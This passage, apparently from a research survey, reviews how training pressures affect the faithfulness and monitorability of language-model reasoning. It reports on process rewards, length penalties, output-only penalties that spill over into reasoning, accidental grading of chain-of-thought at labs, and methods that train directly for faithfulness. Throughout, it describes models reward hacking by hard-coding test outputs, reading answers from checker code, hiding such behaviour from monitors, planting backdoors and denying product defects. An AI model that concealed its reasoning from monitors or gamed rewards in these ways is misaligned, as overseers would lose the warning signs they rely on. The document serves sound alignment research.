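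Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any trick that raises every step's total (its own score plus those of later steps) by the same amount, because it compares these totals only with one another. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds the same amount to every step's own score, which raises the totals of early steps most, or one that appears in only some of the responses. The restriction greatly reduces the opportunities for reward hacking, but the PRM still scores the hardest problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness less well on harder datasets.

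Ye and colleagues use the process reward model (PRM) as a filter rather than a reward. They sample more solutions than they need, keep the correct ones with the highest step scores, and train on these using the ordinary outcome reward. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM helped. About a third of the flawed solutions still remained.

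### The missing measurement

Searches found no study that measured causal dependence before and after process-reward training. Yu and colleagues tracked it during outcome-only training. They also rewarded causal importance, but those rewards targeted dependence itself rather than the quality of steps.

The nearest comparison uses "faithful" in a different sense. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether each reasoning step agrees with the documents in the prompt, but a step can agree fully and still have no effect on the answer. Training Qwen3-1.7B to give better answers lowered the agreement score from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model, and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding rewards from a PRM trained to detect unsupported steps improved both the answers and the score, and larger models also benefited. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly uses step rewards to discourage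 claims that the source material doesn't support.

It isn't clear whether rewarding individual steps would make a model's answers depend more or less on its reasoning. As in the earlier example of two routes to an answer, better steps could make the reasoning more useful to rely on. But if the model could already do as well by answering directly, it could improve its steps without using them.

To settle the question, researchers could train copies of one model with outcome rewards, step rewards or both, and test them at regular points during training by cutting their reasoning short. The tests should include some tasks with strong direct routes and some with weak ones. They should also compare the copies at similar accuracy, because in the puzzle experiments dependence rose reliably only where accuracy improved a lot.

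## Rewards and penalties on what the reasoning says

Developers also reward or penalise features of the reasoning other than the correctness of its steps, such as its length, its language, or whether it mentions a particular subject. A model can often get the reward or avoid the penalty by changing only the wording of its reasoning. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the model drops words that a reader needed.

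### One reward for the text, another for the answer

In March 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to predict, before any training, which rewards will make reasoning less informative. They split the total reward into two parts:

total reward = output reward + text reward

The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether a program passes its tests. The text reward depends only on what the reasoning says. It shapes the words, while the output reward shapes the computation that the model performs as it writes them. The pair can be

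- *aligned*, if text that earns a high text reward makes the model do computation that also improves its output,
- *orthogonal*, if some text can earn a high text reward and still accurately describe the computation behind a good output,
- *in conflict*, if text that earns a high text reward can't describe that computation.

One of their test tasks was to follow a series of coin flips and name the final side, much like the earlier example of serial computation. Suppose the coin starts heads up, the instructions are "flip, leave, flip, flip", and the output reward is 1 for answering "tails". The table adds three text rewards. The length penalty is modelled on one that Kaufmann and colleagues used, and the other two are invented.

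| Text reward | Reasoning that would earn it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each correct side | "Flip, so tails. Leave, still tails. Flip, so heads. Flip, so tails." | Aligned |
| A point for writing in capitals | "FLIP, SO TAILS. LEAVE, STILL TAILS. FLIP, SO HEADS. FLIP, SO TAILS." | Orthogonal |
| A heavy penalty for each character | "ttht" | In conflict |

The model has to track the coin to earn the points for correct sides, and it can then answer by repeating the last entry. Using capitals makes no meaningful difference. Under the length penalty, the four letters still record the coin's position after each instruction, so the answer could depend entirely on them. But someone who saw only "ttht" couldn't tell that it was about a coin, which is what the monitor in the experiment had to detect.

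As predicted, monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. The same happened in a second task, where the model planted a backdoor in code and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. These two tasks were a favourable test, though, because their rewards were fairly clear-cut, and many real rewards are harder to classify.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found that models had much more difficulty learning to satisfy conflicting rewards than the other kinds. They attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly, which they think also explains why pressure on the reasoning led to no observed hiding in some earlier studies. However, a penalty that has little effect in a short experiment may have more in a long training run. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising unwanted content in a model's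 reasoning could stop the model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

Process rewards are meant to be aligned, but how aligned they are depends on the scorer's accuracy. One PRM described earlier gave full marks to a sentence that contained no mathematics.

### Length penalties

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to penalise it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. The coin task shows how that could happen, but an experiment with a milder penalty had a more encouraging result.

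*Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on mathematics with this reward:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × *S*(*z*))

*z* = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation

Accuracy is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, and *S*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets longer. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to the same question. With α at 0.4, a correct response earns 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. Even an extremely long correct response earns at least 0.6, while a wrong one earns nothing, so the model never gains by replacing a correct response with a shorter wrong one.

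The researchers then ran a hint test on 5,000 MMLU questions. Models acknowledged hints more often the more the penalty had shortened their reasoning on a separate set of mathematics problems. Short responses tended to acknowledge hints more often even before training, but this explained only part of the increase. For the strongest penalty on Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for length, and the researchers could not find the cause.

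An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported the opposite. It searched the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as acknowledgement. The new experiment used a judge that counted only explicit statements that the answer depended on the hint. When the researchers applied this standard to the earlier paper's models, acknowledgement rose with the penalty too.

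Both results may be right. A model trained to be brief could drop passing remarks about a professor and keep the ones that determine its answer. These hints also take only a few words to mention. The penalty in the coin task left little room for the working itself, whereas this one left plenty of room for a sentence about a professor.

The milder penalty made the model take more shortcuts. Given a long text with one misspelt word, Qwen3-4B counted the errors correctly in 94% of attempts before training and 84% afterwards. In half of its failures, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time instead of individual words. Telling it to work step by step made it check word by word again. The trained model's reasoning still described what it was doing.

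How a penalty is distributed across reasoning steps also affects how much useful reasoning it removes. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step severely lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard competition problems. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. A more selective penalty gave the same accuracy with responses of 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. The comparison did not measure faithfulness, but it suggests that only some of the reasoning can be cut without lowering accuracy.

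### Rewards for language and form

Models rewarded only for correct answers sometimes switch between languages in the middle of their reasoning. Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. The model then mostly kept to the user's language and performed as well as before. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar reward, which kept the language stable but slightly reduced coding performance.

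These rewards probably have little effect on faithfulness, because a model can usually describe the same computation in either language. They make the text easier to read but no more accurate about how the model reached its answer.

Rewards for form can also cause harm when a model can satisfy them too literally. *CLARity* (2025) tested a reward that checked for consistent reasoning by matching fixed patterns of words. Accuracy on the validation questions fell by 11.4%. The model wrote shorter responses in a set format that matched the patterns, and it barely improved on questions from other fields.

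### Penalising only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, showed that a penalty on the output alone can still change the content of the reasoning. Developers therefore may not avoid all of these problems by never scoring the reasoning, as OpenAI had recommended after Baker and colleagues' experiments. The researchers call this effect spillover and identify two causes.

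The simpler cause is that the same parameters generate both the reasoning and the final message. Training a model to avoid a subject in its final message can therefore make it avoid that subject in its reasoning too.

The other cause is that the reasoning influences the output. Suppose a model's final message mentions a leaked answer 80% of the time when its reasoning does, and 10% of the time when its reasoning does not. If training deducts one point whenever the final message mentions the leak, the model loses an average of 0.8 points when its reasoning mentions the leak and 0.1 when it does not. Training therefore favours leaving the leak out of the reasoning, even though nobody scored the reasoning.

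The paper proposes a remedy for each cause. In "mind and face", one model writes the reasoning and a separate model writes the output, so that training the second can't alter the first. "Reward targeting" changes which rewards reach the reasoning. Let *R* be the reward for the task and *P* the penalty on the output, written as a negative number:

| Tokens in | Ordinary training | Reward targeting |
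|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | *R* + *P* | *R* |
| The output | *R* + *P* | *R* + *P* |

The researchers tested both remedies on three tasks, with ten runs of each arrangement. Their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, gives these results:

| Task | The output must not | Reasoning after ordinary training | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that is stored in the program that checks it | Mention reading that program | Mentions it less, though the model still reads the answer there | Mentions it as before, with a high reward |
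| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Write out the expanded derivative | No longer contains the expanded derivative | Mostly contains it again, with the same reward |
| Answer a question whose answer is in a hint | Mention the hint | Mentions it much less, though the model still uses it | Mentions it about as often as without the penalty, but the reward is close to zero |

In the hint task, each remedy also lowered the reward when used alone. The abstract's claim that the remedies improve both monitorability and performance over ordinary training holds for only two of the paper's three tasks.

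The polynomial task isn't an example of hiding either, because the penalty changed how the model reasoned. A reader objected that the unwanted behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, and that the model had stopped doing this. One of the researchers agreed. Nothing suggests that the new reasoning was less faithful than the old.

The other two tasks are better evidence of concealment, because the model could hardly have got the answers without reading the program or using the hint. In both tasks, though, the model could do so without writing about it. The researchers say their results don't contradict earlier findings that models keep reasoning openly when the task requires it.

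Learning to hide part of their reasoning sometimes made models worse at the task, but this effect may not last. In an earlier version of the program-reading task, a penalty scored by a language model lowered the average success rate by 11 points, to 83%. One run that was four times as long reached 87%, and by then its reasoning hardly ever mentioned reading the program. A single run is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on conflicting rewards being hard to learn.

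Spillover also complicates the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues, in which the output reward affects the computation and only the text reward affects the words. A developer who classifies rewards by what the scorer reads would find no text reward in any of these three tasks.

### What developers disclose

A review of training reports for open-weight models found that most developers shape the reasoning before reinforcement learning starts, by fine-tuning on examples filtered for readability. Many also train on human-style preferences afterwards, often without reporting whether the reward model used at that stage can see the reasoning.

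| Model | Known pressure on the reasoning | Did a reward model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Filtering for readability, reward for consistent language | Yes for harmlessness, no for helpfulness |
| Qwen3 | Filtering out guesswork, unreadable text and reasoning that contradicts the answer | Not stated |
| MiniMax-M1 | Few details about the fine-tuning examples | Yes, extensively |
| Kimi K2 | A length penalty that keeps reasoning to a paragraph at most | Not stated |

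MiniMax's reward model turned out to favour long reasoning. The model being trained repeatedly exploited this, and the developers had to keep recalibrating the scores.

Filtering training examples could affect faithfulness as much as rewards do. If some examples use a shortcut and the filter removes those whose reasoning mentions it, the model learns from examples that use the shortcut without mentioning it. The reviewers raised this as a research question and had no experiment showing how often it happens.

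Leading closed developers say that they try not to train on the reasoning, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. It also notes that training can affect reasoning indirectly over generations of models, because it fine-tunes new models on transcripts from older ones, and some distant ancestors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

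There had been at least two earlier exposures. The one involving Opus 4 came from unclear priorities within the company, and a separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples late in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the same check would find one about 1% of the time. A better test for rare cases is to change only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

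Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but that these accidents are not the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the output, which training scores, and Greenblatt thinks the effect of that scoring then spreads to the reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the spillover would be much larger than in the experiments.

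### When the category is unclear

Real rewards can be hard to classify, as an accident at OpenAI shows. OpenAI found that some of its graders, language models that score responses, had been able to read the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. OpenAI reported that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

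In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but describes a possibility that the evidence doesn't exclude. The model might mention a misaligned goal in only 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 of every million episodes overall, and the grader might penalize it only then. The reward would be orthogonal nearly everywhere and in conflict in those few cases, so a general measure of monitorability might not register the change. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals, and its developers would lose a warning sign. Redwood puts the probability of this at roughly 3%.

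How a reward is categorized can also depend on its strength. A length penalty leaves room to explain the working only if it is mild enough, and the threshold depends on how much the model needs to write, which varies between tasks and can change as the model learns. Similarly, a penalty on mentioning a shortcut doesn't reduce transparency until the model finds a shortcut that increases its reward. Developers therefore can't classify such rewards in advance unless they know what the model will learn.

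The framework also assumes that the reasoning is already transparent, and it mainly concerns computation that has to pass through the text. Models that leave out a professor's hint or a loan applicant's nationality don't meet that assumption, because they learned to omit this information without any penalty on the text. An orthogonal reward would give such a model no reason to become more transparent, and the framework predicts only that the reward would not make it less so.

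## Training aimed directly at faithfulness

Most rewards on reasoning text give a model no incentive to report influences it would otherwise leave out, so some researchers have trained for faithfulness directly. One attempt used rewards for causal importance and sufficiency. Another, verbalization fine-tuning, taught a model to report when a cue had influenced it. Both met the objection that a model can satisfy the measure without becoming faithful. The most useful evidence about such methods comes from tests that the training did not reward.

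### Predicting the answer to an altered question

If reasoning describes what drives a model's answers, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model would say if the question changed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a training method:

1. Insert a cue into a two-option question, and keep a second version without the cue.
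2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Show another model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer to the version without.
4. Count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.
5. If it is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
6. Train the model to make faithful texts more likely and unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat.

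One question was how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment beside option A, "four times as much", marked it as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote only that the correct answer was A, which gave a reader no reason to expect that it would answer B, "twice as much", without the comment. After training, the model still answered A, but it worked out that the force doubles, noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", and wrote that it would follow the comment anyway. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer B without the comment.

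A model would not reliably earn this reward by always saying that a cue influenced its answer. When the cue makes no difference, that claim leads the simulator to the wrong prediction.

Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms much as Xiong and colleagues did, but take the square root of the product. Detecting 50% of cue-driven answers and clearing 98% of the others therefore gives a score of 70%. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

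The rewriting in step 5 made training about five times faster. With rewriting, the model reached 78% on MMLU after two hours. With reinforcement learning alone, which selected among eight texts the model wrote itself, it took more than ten hours. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

The main tests outside the training data used new cues and questions. On new cues, the score was 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. A smaller model trained on MMLU also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions. These tests still relied on a simulator and on cues that favour an option, so they measured whether disclosure spread to similar cases, not whether the answers depended on the reasoning.

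The method mostly failed on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Although the model had trained on the same four cues and fitted its training examples perfectly, it didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation.

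Training on cues didn't help with more general changes to a question either, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. When Hase and Potts trained on general changes directly, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points on SNLI and not at all on MMLU. On two of the other datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because of the reasoning. Part of the difficulty is that the model isn't shown which change the simulator will face. In one experiment the cue appeared only in the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react, and it guessed which cue to discuss.

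### Weakening the direct route

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change how the model learns from the reward, but not the reward itself. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, so it could earn the reward on 75% of problems by copying the guess without doing any arithmetic.

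Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model roughly that. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model followed wrong guesses more and more often. It mentioned the guess in its reasoning at a low, unstable rate.

Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the way each update adjusts the model:

| Method | Change during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot draw directly on the prompt, only on the reasoning |
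| Gradient mask | The answer draws on the prompt as usual, but the update does not directly strengthen that connection |
| CoT gradient | Only the positions of the reasoning tokens directly shape the change in parameters |
| FACT | A small disruptive change to the network's representation of the prompt makes the prompt less reliable |

None of these restrictions applies when the model writes its responses, so it can still read the professor's guess and copy it.

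All four methods made the professor's guess appear in the reasoning much more often. But most still levelled off near 75% accuracy, so the model was often still using the guess while now mentioning it. On problems where the guess was wrong, CoT gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary training and the other three methods, which suggests that the model relied less on the guess.

The count of mentions is generous, because it includes any reasoning that contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, so does any correct working. A stronger check was to change the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measure how far the model's answer probabilities moved each time:

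score = (shift from changing the reasoning − shift from changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two shifts)

Shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5. A negative score means the answer follows the prompt more than the reasoning. Ordinary training pushed the score further below zero over time. With CoT gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently. The training did not reward this score, so the improvement is good evidence that the answers came to depend more on the written reasoning.

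A second task rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. Under every method, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass many of these tests by storing the expected outputs in a table, and only about 32% of its solutions passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never showed the table. The gradient mask did no better, but with the other three methods the reasoning showed the table much more often. Judgments from a separate model confirmed this pattern, and results were similar for a 12-billion-parameter model.

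In the most demanding check, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. Models trained with CoT gradient and models trained the ordinary way followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. But among responses that followed a hint, the share that disclosed it fell during ordinary training and did not fall with CoT gradient, where it reached about 90% by the looser of two counts. The two masks needed too much memory and computing to test at this scale.

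Jia and colleagues also estimated the same dependence from gradients inside the network, and these measures generally agreed with the behaviour. The measures need more validation. The researchers checked whether the measures ranked two models in the same order as four judges of hint disclosure did, and one measure, based on hiding the reasoning from the model, ranked them in the opposite order.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

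The methods so far were mostly tested on planted hints. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a more general property, the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt, the model writes several texts, and each earns

reward = (1 ÷ output length) × ln(*p*ₒ ÷ *p*ₐ)

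Here *p*ₒ is the probability of the output after its own reasoning, and *p*ₐ is the output's probability averaged over all the sampled pieces of reasoning, including its own. Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning and the output is a single token. If the output's probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after each of the four, the choice of reasoning makes no difference and the reward is zero.

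The formula uses only the model's own probabilities for texts that GRPO already samples. Nobody has to label bad behaviour in advance, and training doesn't expose the model to a particular monitor that it could learn to fool.

A model could exploit the reward by writing "blue" before every approved loan and "green" before every rejected one. Its reasoning would then predict the output perfectly without explaining it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because a monitor may be unable to extract the information in the text.

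To discourage private codes, the newer method limits how far the model can depart from its original way of turning a given text into an output. It measures the departure with the chi-squared divergence:

divergence = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² ÷ old probability

If the original model approved half of all loans after the word "blue" and the trained model approves 90%, the divergence is 0.16 ÷ 0.5 + 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. One experiment set the limit at 0.4. The model can still change which texts it writes, but training discourages it from changing what a given text leads to.

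### Results on degraded and ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating while hiding this from a monitor. After the repair training, a fixed monitor that had played no part in it read the reasoning:

| Version | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheating caught | False alarms |
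|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the divergence limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised many more false alarms, and the model solved far fewer tasks. Even with the limit, most of the remaining cheating went undetected.

The largest change was that the model cheated less, although the reward did not measure cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model keeps its behaviour and describes it more openly, from *replacement*, in which it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. To find out which had happened, they gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original cheating model and had it write the code. The original model solved 47.6% of the tasks, almost the same as the repaired model's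 48.2%, so the improvement was mostly replacement. This is also evidence against the repaired model's reasoning having a hidden meaning that only it could use, because the original model got nearly the same results from it.

In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and to write less revealing reasoning. Repair training reduced the denials from 55.6% of the relevant conversations to 24.5%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the repair training.

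The third case was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained with a length penalty to reason briefly. A judge model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On graduate-level science questions, the penalty had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. Repair training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because an appendix table lists a score of 3.47 for the same repaired setting. That is slightly below the score before repair, so the two evaluations can't be directly comparable.

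The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors then read part of its reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 points. A simple classifier based on the network's internal activity improved by 3 to 9 points. This is a useful check because the reward used neither safety labels nor internal activity.

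The evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning is weaker. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of texts containing at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. On the science questions, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5% for the ordinary model and from 37.4% to 41.9% for the compressed one, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The texts also became longer, so they had more chances to contain such a passage. On ethical questions, the share rose too, but these passages made up a smaller part of the text.

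### Whether the cue caused the answer

A monitor's detection score can also rise without the monitor getting better at detecting the answers a cue caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with a cue and 10% of the time without it. The cue then caused at least three quarters of the hinted answers, but nobody knows which ones. If a monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, the cue might have caused all the flagged answers, in which case the detection rate is 60 ÷ 75 = 80%. But the flags might also include the entire quarter that would have occurred anyway, in which case the rate is 35 ÷ 75 = 47%.

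In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a standard monitorability score gives only the upper figure, and derived the lower one. They then trained three models to describe how added information, cues and pressure affected their decisions. The methods they tried were imitating better explanations that the model had written with extra guidance, matching the word-by-word predictions of a copy of the model that had that guidance, and reinforcement learning.

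Fu and colleagues checked their results on a separate benchmark of twelve tasks, using three monitors that had not supplied the rewards. The upper figure for a score combining detection with a low false-alarm rate rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower figure rose in 26. Results on some individual tasks got worse, and Fu and colleagues say the gains don't establish that faithfulness improved.

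A model can score higher on their reinforcement learning reward by following cues more often, provided it says so. The reward gives 4 points for following a cue openly, 0 for neither following it nor claiming to, and −2 when the reasoning and the answer disagree. Counterfactual Simulation Training could also encourage models to follow cues, because it gives extra weight to reasoning that corrects a simulator's mistake, and such mistakes occur mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly steady in large models, but a higher weight could increase it.

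### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

Training a model on one faithfulness test would be more convincing if it also improved the model's results on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning and scored them with one test. They trained the model either to imitate the best one or, using DPO, to prefer it to the worst. They then evaluated the trained model on the other tests.

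Four of the tests edit the reasoning using methods that Lanham and colleagues introduced: truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrasing and filler. The fifth compares the input words that most affect the reasoning with those that most affect the answer. The sixth changes the model's parameters to make the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes.

Training on an editing test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the unlearning test improved the other scores in 47 of 55, but the changes were often small. On one set of questions, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test.

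The editing tests agreed less with one another. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with the roughly half expected if training had no systematic effect. Three of these tests give higher scores when the answer changes with the reasoning, while the paraphrase test gives higher scores when the answer stays the same. A model whose answers became more fragile would score higher on the first three without describing its decisions more faithfully.

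There are some signs that improving one measure of faithfulness may worsen another. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, though that could easily be chance. When Sun and colleagues merged two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal value of zero.

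Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results vary so much with how a judge identifies an acknowledgement, so the study can't show whether training a model to depend on its reasoning also makes it disclose more. The loan experiment showed that dependence doesn't guarantee disclosure.

### The case for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each response by itself, but some faults show up only when responses are compared. For example, a model that adopts each user's opinion may sound reasonable in every conversation but contradict itself between them. Pres and colleagues propose scoring sets of related responses, such as by giving a set 0 if its responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't.

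For written reasoning, the test would change the factor presented as decisive in the text and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model rejects a loan because the applicant's income is too low, and still rejects it for the same stated reason when the income is high, the pair scores −1. This catches false reasons better than missing ones, because a model that used both income and nationality could pass without mentioning nationality.

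Pres and colleagues treat Counterfactual Simulation Training as another form of self-consistency. They present an argument rather than a new training experiment, so there is no outside check to assess. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by giving overly cautious responses that commit to little and so avoid contradiction. They suggest combining the measure with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier version.

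Training a model to be consistent can also make its behavior worse. If a model's reasoning denies that the user's opinion mattered when it did, training could improve the model by making it either admit the influence or ignore the opinion. But a model that agrees with every user and says so is also consistent. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, and it also backfired when Turpin and colleagues compared it with verbalization fine-tuning.
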